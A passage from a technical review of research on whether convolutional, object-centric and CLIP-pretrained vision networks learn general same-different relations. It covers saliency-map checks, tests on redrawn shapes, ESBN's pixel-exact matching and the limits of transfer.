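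Plain gradients passed both tests, and SmoothGrad maps also changed substantially when the labels were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps even after the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network.

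The result for integrated gradients is relevant to Puebla and Bowers's maps. In that test, maps made with random weights still looked much like the originals, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value was also similar. The signs of the pixels' scores changed, but Puebla and Bowers plotted absolute values, which hide the signs. Maps of an untrained ResNet-50, drawn the same way, would show how much of the spread comes from training.

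Later work has qualified these checks. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test, so whether a method passes depends partly on the images and the task. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the original checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses random weights only as a supplementary test, citing known shortcomings.

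A more demanding approach is to give networks problems where researchers know which inputs matter. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, tested 14 methods on short lists of inputs whose labels followed logical rules. They added irrelevant inputs and measured how often at least one necessary input scored lower than the highest-scoring irrelevant one. Among networks that solved their task perfectly, this happened in about 25% of cases for integrated gradients, the best method on this measure, and in 35% for attention weights.

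All the methods had trouble with the exclusive-or rule, which is true when exactly one input is true, so with two inputs it is true when they differ. Schwenke and Atzmueller argue that such rules are rare in ordinary image recognition, which would explain why attribution often works reasonably well there. Same-different tasks are an exception, because comparing two black-and-white patterns means applying this rule to every pair of corresponding pixels. But their tests didn't include plain gradients or SmoothGrad, and their networks were much smaller than ResNet-50.

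New attribution methods have mostly been tested on images other than those used in same-different tasks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports improvements on photographs of pets, flowers and everyday objects. Its tests include deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the network's output falls. Insertion adds those pixels first to a baseline image and records how quickly the output rises. These tests can show that a method finds influential pixels, but not whether a network needs two matching pairs or only one.

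*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) separates three requirements for a good map: it should identify the pixels the network relies on, fall on the object, and change when it is computed for a different class. If a network's probabilities for "same" and "different" add up to 1, any pixel that raises one probability lowers the other by the same amount. The maps for the two classes then differ only in sign, so maps of absolute values are identical and can't meet the last requirement.

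A simpler concern is that the published examples may not be typical, since Vaishnav and Serre, like Puebla and Bowers, show maps for a few sample images. Researchers could instead add up the scores in and around each shape for several thousand images of problem 5. If one pair received most of the total in nearly every image, the pattern would at least be systematic.

### Changing the pair that the map leaves dark

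*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful if it correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the input. The changed input should also resemble what the model saw in training. This definition comes from work on text, but it could be used to adapt the AABC test to GAMR's maps. If GAMR ignores the dark pair on problem 5, breaking up that pair should not affect its answer.

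Researchers would take an AABB image that GAMR classifies correctly and whose map highlights the two A shapes. They would replace one or more shapes with new outlines from the same drawing program, in the same positions and of similar size, and run the trained network again. The table shows the answer that each of three possible rules would give.

| Altered image | Any one matching pair is enough | Only the highlighted pair counts | Both pairs must match |
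|---|---|---|---|
| AABC (one B replaced) | matching | matching | non-matching |
| ACBB (one A replaced) | matching | non-matching | non-matching |
| AACC (both Bs replaced by copies of a new shape) | matching | matching | matching |

The last row is a control. If the answer often changed there, replacing shapes would be disturbing the network for some other reason. The ACBB images are useful because a network may use whichever pair is easiest to find. When that pair disappears, the network could use the other one, and the map of the original image does not show this.

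On problem 22, researchers would make two copies of the image, replacing the unhighlighted shape in the first and one of the highlighted shapes in the second. If GAMR relies only on the two highlighted shapes, its answer should change only for the second copy. If it accepts any matching pair, its answer should stay "matching" for both, and if it needs three identical shapes, its answer should change for both.

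Replacing a shape is better than erasing it. Erasing the dark pair on problem 5 would also change the number of shapes and the amount of ink, and would give GAMR a kind of image it had never seen in training. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that a network can calculate its answer differently on an altered image than it did on the original, so the paper also compares the network's internal activity on the two images. Researchers could do the same here, with the AACC images as a baseline, since changing any shape should change the internal activity somewhat.

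Vaishnav and Serre report no such test on problem 5 or 22, so their claim that GAMR ignores the other pair or the third shape is based on the maps. Puebla and Bowers did change images in this way, but to test a different network, the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN), which receives each shape as a separate image. They trained ten copies of it on centred shapes, and it then classified unfamiliar kinds of shape perfectly, which could suggest that it had learned a general idea of sameness.

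ESBN then received pairs of random-noise images, in which the second was a copy of the first with between 0 and 1,000 pixels inverted. The network's probability of "same" was almost 1 for exact copies, but inverting a single pixel brought it close to 0. The noise was unfamiliar in both cases, so unfamiliarity can't explain the drop. ESBN had learned to check whether two whole images were identical pixel by pixel, which also explains why it couldn't learn the task when the shapes appeared in random positions.

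## Does the learned comparison survive when the shapes are drawn differently?

Whether two shapes match doesn't depend on their colour or line thickness. A network that has learned to compare the outlines in SVRT problem 1 should therefore also be able to compare coloured polygons or arrows. Puebla and Bowers (2022) checked this in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?* by training networks on the original outlines and testing them on images that followed the same rule but looked different.

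Puebla and Bowers took networks pretrained on photographs and trained ten copies of each on 28,000 images from problem 1. Each copy then classified 5,600 new images from problem 1 and 5,600 from each of nine redrawn sets. They measured the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, so that a threshold unsuited to the new drawings would not lower the score. They call an area of at least 0.9 "outstanding", at least 0.8 "excellent" and at least 0.7 "acceptable". These names are generous, since a network with an area of 0.8 still gives a randomly chosen non-matching image a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen matching one a fifth of the time.

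### Nine ways to redraw problem 1

ResNet-50 scored above 0.9 on new images from problem 1. The table lists its scores on the redrawn sets beside those of the better of two relation networks, which compare every pair of positions in the image.

| Redrawn set | Shapes | Difference between non-matching shapes | ResNet-50 | Relation network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | random polygons | unrelated polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
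| Regular | regular polygons | separately drawn polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Open | random polygons with a gap | unrelated polygons | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Wider line | random polygons with thicker lines | unrelated polygons | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Scrambled | regular polygons | one is a cut-up copy of the other | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.8 or more |
| Random colour | random polygons in one random colour | unrelated polygons | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
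| Filled | solid black polygons | unrelated polygons | 0.7 or less | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Lines | two open squares joined into a bent line | mirror images | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |
| Arrows | lines with one or two arrowheads | arrowheads reversed | 0.7 or less | 0.7 or less |

Both networks did best on the sets that look most like the SVRT outlines. Networks with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the networks had not learned the abstract relations "same" and "different", because those relations are equally present in every set.

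But the sets also differ in how similar their non-matching shapes are. In problem 1 and in the filled and random-colour sets, these shapes are unrelated, so a rough comparison is usually enough. In the lines set, the second shape is a mirror image of the first, so a network needs a finer comparison than it ever needed in training. Messina and colleagues' networks accepted nearly all the mirrored copies in problem 20 as matches, even though the drawing style was familiar.

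A low score on lines or arrows may therefore come from a comparison that was already too coarse on the original outlines. An earlier version of the study, *Can Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Same-Different Relations?* (Puebla and Bowers, 2021), used another lines set with the same property. Each shape was two separate vertical lines, and non-matching shapes differed only in the gap between the lines. ResNet-50 also did poorly on this set.

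The filled and random-colour sets are better evidence that the comparison depends on appearance. They differ from the irregular set, on which ResNet-50 did well, only in how the polygons are drawn. Their non-matching polygons differ from each other as much as those in the irregular set, and both polygons in an image always have the same colour.

### Giving each shape its own image

Kim and colleagues found that networks easily learn to compare patches that are already separated. Puebla and Bowers tested whether separation also helps when the shapes are drawn differently from those in training. They put each shape in its own image and used a Siamese network, which passed both images through the same ResNet and joined the two resulting lists of numbers before classifying the pair.

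The Siamese networks learned from irregular polygons instead of SVRT outlines. The ResNet-50 version did acceptably on arrows but poorly on the scrambled and lines sets, and the ResNet-152 version also did poorly on random colours. Each network received one shape at a time, so difficulty in finding or separating the shapes can't explain these failures.

It's harder to say how much the separation helped. The open, wider-line, filled and random-colour sets are all variations on the irregular polygons these networks were trained on, so their training images were more like the test images than the SVRT outlines were. A fair comparison would require training an ordinary ResNet-50 on the same polygons.

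The way a Siamese network combines its two lists may also limit it. The layer after the join has separate weights for every feature, and training adjusts those weights only for features that vary among polygons. If arrows activate other features, the network has not learned to compare those features. A fixed formula that treats every feature alike would avoid this problem, and several later networks use one.

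### Four tasks about sameness

In their 2024 study, Puebla and Bowers extended the test to object-centric models, which try to separate an image into objects before relating them. They used four tasks, three of them from research on animals by the psychologist David Premack:

- **Match-to-sample:** Which of two shapes at the bottom matches the one at the top?
- **Same-different:** Do the two shapes match?
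- **Second-order same-different:** Do two pairs have the same relation, with either both pairs matching or neither?
- **Relational match-to-sample:** Which of two pairs at the bottom has the same relation as the pair at the top?

More species pass match-to-sample than same-different, and the fewest pass relational match-to-sample. Children learn the three tasks in that order. Animals can also take shortcuts. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, note that animals' success on relational match-to-sample turned out to depend on large arrays of objects, and these arrays differ in how varied they look overall.

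Puebla and Bowers trained ten copies of each network on SVRT outlines, with 28,000 images for each of the first two tasks, 98,000 for second-order same-different and 196,000 for relational match-to-sample. They then tested the networks on 13 redrawn sets: the nine in the table above and four others from the 2022 study, which show rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles. The table below gives accuracies in per cent. Except in the first row, these are averages over the redrawn sets. Guessing would give 50% on every task.

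| Network | Match-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, familiar drawings | 99.2 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 93.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| OCRAbs | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5* |
| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7* | 55.5* |
| RViT | 81.7 | 67.5 | 49.8* | 50.0* |
| SA-RN | 81.7 | 67.2 | 50.0* | 50.0* |

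An asterisk marks a network that did not reach high accuracy on familiar drawings either. GAMR is the network with guided attention and a memory. OCRA examines the image through a movable window, RViT is a vision transformer that repeatedly processes its own output, and SA-RN passes the objects it finds to a relation network. OCRAbs is a later design by Webb and co-workers, who also called it OCRA, so Puebla and Bowers gave it a longer name. Puebla and Bowers also tested CLIP-ViT, a network pretrained on captioned images, which is not in the table.

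Accuracy varied widely between the redrawn sets, which the averages don't show. On match-to-sample, ResNet-50 scored above 90% only on the irregular and open sets. Its overall average was 65.1%, so its average on the other 11 must have been about 60%. Even OCRA, the best network on this task, reached high accuracy on only six of the 13 sets.

Unlike the 2022 study, this one reports accuracy, which an unsuitable decision threshold can lower. This could explain part of the drop on same-different. It is less likely to explain errors on match-to-sample, where the network chooses between left and right, so a general tendency to judge shapes as similar favours neither answer. ResNet-50 still scored only 65.1% on that task, so a shifted threshold is unlikely to be its main problem.

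For the object-centric models, the threshold may matter more. All five in the table were more accurate on match-to-sample than on same-different, and RViT and SA-RN fell from 81.7% to below ResNet-50's accuracy. Match-to-sample only requires judging which of two shapes is more like the sample, whereas same-different requires a fixed threshold for how alike two shapes must be. These models may have learned a measure of similarity that carries over to new drawings better than their threshold does.

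### Are the harder tasks a further failure?

The object-centric models have a smaller advantage on the tasks that compare relations. GAMR beat ResNet-50 by 16 points on match-to-sample, 11 on same-different and six or seven on the other two. OCRAbs lost its lead. Puebla and Bowers take this as a sign that the harder tasks require more than separating the objects.

Some of the loss would occur without any new demand, because second-order same-different requires two judgements about pairs. If a network judges each pair correctly with probability *a*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the final answer right when both judgements are right or both are wrong:

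accuracy = *a*² + (1 − *a*)²

If GAMR did equally well on every redrawn set, its 79.8% on same-different would become 67.8% by this formula. At the other extreme, if it were perfect on some sets and at chance on the rest, the two judgements together would be as accurate as one, and its average would stay at 79.8%. GAMR's actual score of 72.3% is between these limits, as are OCRAbs's 65.4% (limits 61.4% and 73.9%) and ResNet-50's 66.3% (limits 57.1% and 68.9%).

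These three networks' lower scores on second-order same-different could come from making the same imperfect comparison twice. The calculation is only a rough check, because Puebla and Bowers trained each network separately for each task.

RViT and SA-RN stayed at chance on the familiar outlines of both harder tasks, so their scores on redrawn shapes can't be used to judge how well a learned rule generalises. OCRA reached only 75.8% and 63.4% on familiar drawings. ResNet-50 learned both tasks, which suggests that a network can fit a task about relations between pairs without first separating objects.

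### A network that passed every redrawn test

The Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) appeared to have solved the problem of generalizing to new shapes. Webb and colleagues designed it to keep the shapes' appearance separate from the rule that relates them. An encoder turns each image, which contains one shape, into a code, a list of numbers *z*. A second part of the network, the controller, writes a label, or key, and a memory stores the code beside it.

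When the next image arrives, ESBN computes the dot product of its code with each stored code. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. It then converts the result into a confidence value between 0 and 1:

*c* = *σ*(*γ* *z*₁·*z*₂ + *β*)

The function *σ* maps any number into this range, and *γ* and *β* are learned constants. The controller receives the confidence value and the stored key, but never the codes. With only two shapes, it writes the first key before receiving any information about either image, so the key is the same for every problem. The answer "same" or "different" therefore depends on the images only through the number *c*.

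Webb and colleagues used 100 Unicode characters and withheld some from training. In the most extreme test, ESBN learned same-different from two characters, which make four training problems, and then had to judge the other 98. It scored at least 95% on same-different and three other tasks in every condition. The other networks failed when trained on so few characters. ESBN did about as well when a random, untrained projection replaced its convolutional encoder. Webb and colleagues took this as a sign that it could apply its rules to any set of objects.

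Puebla and Bowers (2023), in *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory*, found that ESBN performed at chance on problem 1 unless they centred each shape in its image. With centred shapes, the same copies of ESBN that later failed the one-pixel noise test were perfect on every redrawn set, including those on which ResNet-50 failed.

Matching images in the centred sets are identical in every pixel, whether they show polygons or arrows. Redrawing the shapes changes both images in the same way, so a rule that checks for identical images still scores 100% on all the sets, as does the intended rule. The noise images distinguished the two rules, because inverting one pixel makes two images unequal without giving a person much reason to call them different.

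ESBN learned a real relation, exact equality, that applies to any image. In that sense it learned something more general than the other networks did. But the relation holds between whole images rather than shapes, so a network can pass every test with new appearances without having learned to recognise a shape that has moved.

### Why one pixel was enough

Puebla and Bowers attribute ESBN's behaviour to the dot product, following Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. They argue that any difference between two codes sharply lowers their similarity, which gives the controller a strong signal. In support, they found that training hardly changed the encoder and that nearly all the learning took place in the controller.

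The dot product is probably only part of the explanation, because it doesn't normally change so sharply when an image changes slightly. If one pixel is inverted in a 32 × 32 noise image with half its 1,024 pixels white, the cosine similarity between the original and the altered image is still about 0.999. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. A controller would need an extremely sharp cut-off to distinguish 0.999 from 1, and ordinary training pairs don't require one.

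A step that comes before the dot product could supply the sharpness. Webb and colleagues normalise each feature over the images in a problem, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With only two images, this removes all information about the size of a difference:

| Feature in image 1 | Feature in image 2 | After normalization | Contribution to the dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
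| 0.2 | 0.9 | −1 and +1 | −1 |
| 0.500 | 0.501 | −1 and +1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

If a code has 100 features, two identical images give a dot product of 0, while two images that differ slightly in every feature give −100, the same as two images with nothing in common. Programs usually add a tiny constant to the divisor, so extremely small differences give a dot product close to 0. ESBN also learns to rescale and shift the normalised features, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.

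If Puebla and Bowers kept this normalization step, it would explain all their findings. One inverted pixel would count as much as a completely different picture. A moved copy would also give about −100 unless the encoder produced almost exactly the same code for it, so the controller would receive similar signals for "same" and "different" pairs and have nothing to learn from. The signal would be available before training, so an untrained encoder would do as well as a trained one. Running the noise test with and without the normalization would check this explanation.

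### The reply, and a model that finds its own objects

Puebla and Bowers report that other researchers, including Vaishnav and Serre, had also found ESBN brittle when shapes moved, noise appeared or the background changed colour. Webb, Mondal and Cohen replied in 2023 that ESBN needs objects to be separated beforehand, but that it generalises rules systematically when they are.

A program that cuts out each object would remove the background colour, but it wouldn't solve the problem of position. Puebla and Bowers had already given ESBN one shape per image, and it still failed when the shape was off-centre. The objects must be separated and also aligned to the pixel. Even that would not be enough for problem 21, where the matching shape is also rotated and resized.

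OCRAbs, the 2023 model by Webb, Mondal and Cohen, does more of this work itself. It starts with slot attention, a procedure in which a small number of codes, called slots, compete for the parts of an image until each ideally covers one object. OCRAbs then gives every object a feature code *z* for its appearance and a separate code for its position. It compares two objects *k* and *k*′ by

*φ*(*z*ₖ, *z*ₖ′) = (*z*ₖ*W*_z · *z*ₖ′*W*_z) *W*_r

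The learned table of weights *W*_z first transforms each feature code. The dot product of two transformed codes gives one number, which *W*_r expands into a list so that the model can add information about position. A transformer then computes the answer from these lists. As in ESBN, the later stages never receive the feature codes themselves, so the rule they learn can't depend on particular shapes.

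The learned comparison carries over fairly well to new Unicode characters. *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Say Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci, 2026) lists results for networks trained on five of 100 characters and tested on the other 95. OCRAbs scored 88.0% on same-different, GAMR 83.5% and ResNet-50 66.6%. On relational match-to-sample, the scores were 85.3%, 72.2% and 49.9%.

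These figures are higher than OCRAbs's 73.9% and 62.5% on Puebla and Bowers's redrawn sets, although five characters are a much poorer training set than thousands of random outlines. The withheld characters are new but come from the same collection as the training characters, whereas switching from SVRT outlines to arrows or filled polygons changes every image. The dot product can't correct for this change because it is computed after the encoder and slots have processed the image. If the encoder and slots give two copies of an unfamiliar shape different codes, the dot product will be low even though the shapes match.

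Slot-DWN, Say Eren and colleagues' own model, uses a stricter comparison. It converts each object's code into a string of zeros and ones and compares the strings bit by bit, using the same small look-up tables for every pair of objects. After training on five characters, it scored 98.6% on the same-different task. After training on only two, it scored 85.3%, while OCRAbs scored 66.5%.

Slot-DWN also lost accuracy when the kind of shape changed. In one test, the networks had to complete a 3 × 3 grid according to a rule. They trained on simple geometric shapes and were then tested on shapes such as stars and card suits. Slot-DWN fell from 94.4% to 83.8% and OCRAbs from 98.3% to 87.5%. Both lost about 11 percentage points, even though Slot-DWN compares bits and OCRAbs uses dot products, so the loss may arise before the comparison.

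### Does failure prove a shortcut?

A network might have learned to compare shapes correctly but fail on unfamiliar ones because its encoder represents them poorly. Similarly, someone who can't read Chinese may overlook a one-stroke difference between two characters but still understand what "same" means. If the network's low score came from this kind of perceptual failure, it wouldn't be evidence of a shortcut.

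Say Eren and colleagues found some direct evidence of such a fault. They trained simple classifiers on Slot-DWN's object codes, taken before any comparison, to tell whether the rule in a grid concerned shape, size, shade or rotation. For size and shade, the classifiers were at least 97% accurate on both familiar and new shapes. Accuracy fell from 64.8% on familiar shapes to 40.1% on new ones for rotation, and from 57.0% to 44.7% for shape, so the codes had lost some of the detail that a comparison would need.

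Puebla and Bowers tested the perception of convolutional networks in another way, by training them on two tasks at once. The networks learned same-different from SVRT outlines only, but they trained on all ten kinds of drawing to tell whether the lower shape was to the left or right of the upper one. Every network was almost perfect on the position task, so they could all find the redrawn shapes. That doesn't show they could make out the details, since a network can locate an arrow without detecting which way its head points.

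The position training also improved same-different judgements on some of the redrawn sets, although the networks had received no same-different labels for them. ResNet-50 no longer did poorly on filled or randomly coloured polygons. Its earlier failure on these images must have been partly due to unfamiliarity, because it still learned the same-different rule only from the original outlines. The benefit was smaller when the second task was to name the drawing style, perhaps because the network then learns features that distinguish the styles.

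ResNet-50 still did poorly on lines and arrows, even after training on images of both. Non-matching shapes in these two sets are nearly identical, which fits the idea that the network compares shapes too coarsely, a shortcut that works on problem 1. But the position task didn't require it to distinguish a bent line from its mirror image, so perception may still be the cause.

In a further simulation with near copies, the networks mostly erred by labelling non-matching shapes "same". This suggests that the two shapes had codes that were too similar. Erratic codes for unfamiliar drawings would explain the errors less well, because they should also have made the networks miss real matches.

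Puebla and Bowers concluded that current convolutional networks can't learn same-different relations and may need some symbolic machinery. In a Nautilus article about the 2021 results, Funke agreed that the networks had not generalised the concept but advised caution about claiming that convolutional networks in general can't learn it. His caution was justified, because the failures depended on how researchers had trained the networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that the same designs that fail after ordinary training succeed with meta-learning, which trains a network across many tasks so that it learns to generalise.

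A test with familiar drawings could show whether the network fails on new shapes because its comparison is too coarse or because it perceives those shapes poorly. Researchers could test a ResNet-50 trained on problem 1 with SVRT outlines in which the second shape is a mirror image of the first or a copy with one bulge moved. If the network classified these pairs as "same", its comparison would be too coarse even for familiar drawings, which would be enough to explain its failure on lines and arrows. If it classified them as "different", the unfamiliar drawing style would be the more likely cause. Researchers could then train a simple classifier on the network's features to distinguish a bent line from its mirror image, which would show whether the necessary detail had reached the comparison.

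## Can pretraining or varied training produce a general same-different rule?

The ResNet-50 that did poorly on redrawn shapes was pretrained on more than a million photographs, so pretraining alone doesn't guarantee a general same-different rule. The strongest evidence that an ordinary network can learn one comes from Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*. They fine-tuned (further trained) a network pretrained on far more images to compare black outlines. It could then also compare handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs with more than 96% accuracy.

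### Transfer to other kinds of object

Tartaglini and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and can relate any patch to any other from its first layer. They started each network from random weights, weights trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, or weights trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match 400 million images with their captions.

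Each network then learned the same-different task from 6,400 images of one kind of object. The four kinds were squiggles (SVRT outlines with thicker lines), handwritten characters, shapes with colours and textures, and photographs of everyday objects. Every image showed two objects in random positions, either identical in every pixel or different. The test objects never appeared in training. The table gives the percentage accuracy of networks that learned from squiggles. It includes ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network slightly larger than ViT-B/16.

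| Network | Pretraining | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 49.8 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 84.8 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 62.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B | ImageNet | 87.0 | 55.3 | 52.8 | 52.5 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 97.7 | 82.9 | 86.9 | 82.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | none | 51.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 95.4 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
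| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |

CLIP pretraining helped most, and it helped the transformer more than ResNet-50. It isn't clear why CLIP is so effective, but Tartaglini and colleagues suggest the reason may be the number of images, their variety, or captions with phrases like "two of". The pretrained features alone are not enough. When the researchers kept the CLIP transformer's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the classifier scored 81.9% on squiggles but no more than 56% on the other kinds of object.

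The scores are medians of five runs, and one of the five CLIP transformers trained on squiggles did much worse on the other kinds of object. The runs differed only in the order of the training images, so whether a network found a rule that transferred depended partly on luck.

Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. A CLIP transformer trained on photographs scored 99.8% on coloured shapes but 68.0% on characters and 50.0% on squiggles. The CLIP ResNet-50 trained on photographs also scored about 50% on squiggles, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.83, so much of its error came from a badly placed threshold. The transformer's area was only 0.63, so a better threshold would have helped it much less.

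### Which shortcuts does this transfer exclude?

Memorised outlines or a trace left by the program that drew the squiggles can't explain the CLIP transformer's scores, because the other objects came from elsewhere. But matching objects were identical in every pixel in all four sets, so a network might have responded to repetition in the image as a whole or compared only a few pixels from each object.

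Tartaglini and colleagues trained the CLIP transformer to compare squares of random noise. It then scored 97.1% on coloured shapes and 96.9% on photographs, but 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. They suspect that it made a local comparison, using one small region of each square, such as two neighbouring pixels in a corner. This would work for textured objects but not for outlines, which are mostly empty space. High accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network compares whole shapes. The transfer from squiggles to characters is stronger evidence, because comparing tiny regions would have failed on both.

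To rule out exact pixel matching, the researchers also made 1,024 realistic images of two 3D objects on a table. They rotated each object randomly, and no two objects in an image had identical pixels. The CLIP transformers had a median accuracy of 80% to 90% without further training, whereas none of the ResNets transferred reliably. Exact pixel matching can't explain these scores, but the 16 objects, which included a mug and a rubber duck, differed in colour and texture as well as shape. A network could therefore have told many of them apart without comparing their shapes.

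### Colour, texture or shape?

In the coloured-shapes set, matching objects had the same shape, texture and colour, while non-matching objects differed in all three. Any one of these properties was therefore enough to classify every training image, just as one matching pair is enough in SVRT problem 5.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested the trained networks on the cases missing from training, pairs that matched in only some properties. They also trained networks on a version of the set in which every object was plain grey, leaving only shape to compare. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled "same".

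| Network | Trained on | Only shape matches | Only colour matches | Colour and shape match | Colour and texture match | All three match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, no pretraining | coloured shapes | 15 | 86 | 87 | 96 | 97 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | coloured shapes | 1 | 12 | 41 | 89 | 100 |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | grey shapes | 4 | 0 | 47 | 2 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | coloured shapes | 11 | 20 | 60 | 47 | 100 |
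| ResNet-50, CLIP | grey shapes | 90 | 5 | 92 | 7 | 100 |

Without pretraining, the transformer mostly compared colours. The CLIP transformer relied less on colour alone, but it still labelled 89% of pairs "same" when their colour and texture matched but their shapes differed. After training on grey shapes, it did so for only 2% of such pairs. Both versions were about 100% accurate on pairs that matched in colour, texture and shape or in none of them, so ordinary test images could not have shown the difference.

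Squiggles may have been such good training material for the CLIP transformer because they have no colour or texture, so a network has to compare shapes.

People seem to find shape easier to compare than these networks do. In *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained people and a twin network, made of two copies of the early convolutional network AlexNet, to compare pairs of objects. In each condition, two of three properties (colour, texture and shape) were relevant, and objects counted as the same if they matched in either one. People learned better when shape was relevant, and the network learned better when it wasn't. On new colours, textures and shapes, people were about 80% accurate. The network reached 62% when colour and texture were relevant, and at most 55% in the other tests.

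This experiment makes it harder to succeed by comparing a single property. If half of the matching pairs agreed only in colour and half only in texture, a perfect comparison of colours would score 75%. The network scored less than that on new objects. It was an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, and AlexNet had done poorly on SVRT problems that ResNets learned, so its failure is weak evidence about newer networks or CLIP pretraining.

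### How far do the results on redrawn shapes conflict?

Puebla and Bowers argue that their 2024 results "cast serious doubts" on the claim that CLIP transformers learn a general same-different relation. They fine-tuned a CLIP transformer on 28,000 images of SVRT outlines and tested it on their 13 redrawn sets. Its accuracy averaged 72.7% and was not high on seven of the sets. If it scored between 90% and 100% on the other six, it averaged between 49% and 58% on those seven, which is close to chance.

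They also objected that Tartaglini and colleagues had tested only nine of the 13 sets and had left out some of the hardest. In the revised study, Tartaglini and colleagues tested all 13 and got the results below for the CLIP transformer trained on squiggles.

| Redrawn set | How non-matching shapes differ | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular, regular, open, wider line, random colour, filled | separately drawn polygons | perfect or nearly perfect |
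| Scrambled | one is a cut-up copy of the other | very slightly lower |
| Arrows | arrowheads reversed | clearly lower |
| Lines | mirror images | below 0.5 |
| Connected squares | mirror images | at chance |
| Connected circles | mirror images | well above chance, but not excellent |
| Rectangles | height or width | slightly above chance |
| Straight lines | length | slightly above chance |

This network did well on seven sets, and Puebla and Bowers's did well on six. If those six are among the seven, the studies disagree about only one set. That difference may come from the measure, because Puebla and Bowers report accuracy, which also depends on the threshold. The networks also trained on different numbers of images, with lines of different thickness.

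Researchers disagree about what the failures mean. In all six harder sets, non-matching shapes are near copies of each other. Tartaglini and colleagues believe that their network has a general but "fuzzy" rule: it answers "same" when two objects are similar enough. The squiggles in its training images were either identical or unrelated, so a loose threshold didn't cause errors in training.

Its errors fit this explanation. On rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles, it labelled more than 99.9% of the images "same". In three of these four sets, it still gave true matches a higher average score for "same" than non-matches (on rectangles, 3.82 compared with 3.45). The researchers also measured how similar the network's internal descriptions of different objects were. In every difficult set except arrows, these descriptions were more alike than in any set on which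 the network did well.

Mirror images give a more direct test, because researchers can use them without changing the drawing style. Tartaglini and colleagues paired each object with its reflection and counted the pair as different:

| Objects | Accuracy with ordinary non-matching pairs | Accuracy with mirrored pairs | Images labelled "same" in the mirrored test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 77.1% | 72.9% |
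| Characters | 97.7% | 51.6% | 98.4% |
| Photographs | 96.7% | 51.8% | 98.2% |

We can work out from the last two columns that the network recognised essentially all the true matches, but also mistook about 46% of the mirrored squiggles, 97% of the mirrored characters and 96% of the mirrored photographs for matches. Its comparison was too coarse even for the kind of drawing it had trained on, and much coarser for the others, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole reason it failed on the lines set.

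Pretraining may have contributed to this. Training programs often flip photographs left to right to create more examples, which can teach a network to ignore which way an object faces. But flipping wouldn't explain the errors on rectangles, which differ in height or width.

Whether such a rule counts as "same-different" depends on which differences it is meant to ignore. In SVRT problem 1, accepting a mirror image is a mistake. On the 3D images, the network had to accept two views of the same mug even though their pixels differed. To succeed on both the 3D images and the rectangles, a network would have to adjust its tolerance to the task, because a strict rule would fail on the 3D images and a loose one fails on the rectangles.

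Puebla and Bowers's other tasks also suggest that their CLIP transformer's comparison worked well on some sets and hardly at all on others. The network averaged 72.7% on same-different, 72.2% on match-to-sample, 71.8% on second-order same-different (judging whether two pairs have the same relation) and 70.7% on relational match-to-sample. If its errors had been spread evenly over the sets, its accuracy on the second-order task would have been about 60%, because that task requires judging two pairs.

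### Training on many kinds of drawing

If models learn a loose comparison because their training images never require a stricter one, more varied images might correct it. Puebla and Bowers tested this by training ResNet-50, GAMR and the CLIP transformer on ten kinds of drawing at once, though their list names only nine and omits the scrambled polygons. The training images included the near copies in the lines and arrows sets. The researchers held back rectangles, straight lines, connected squares and connected circles for the test.

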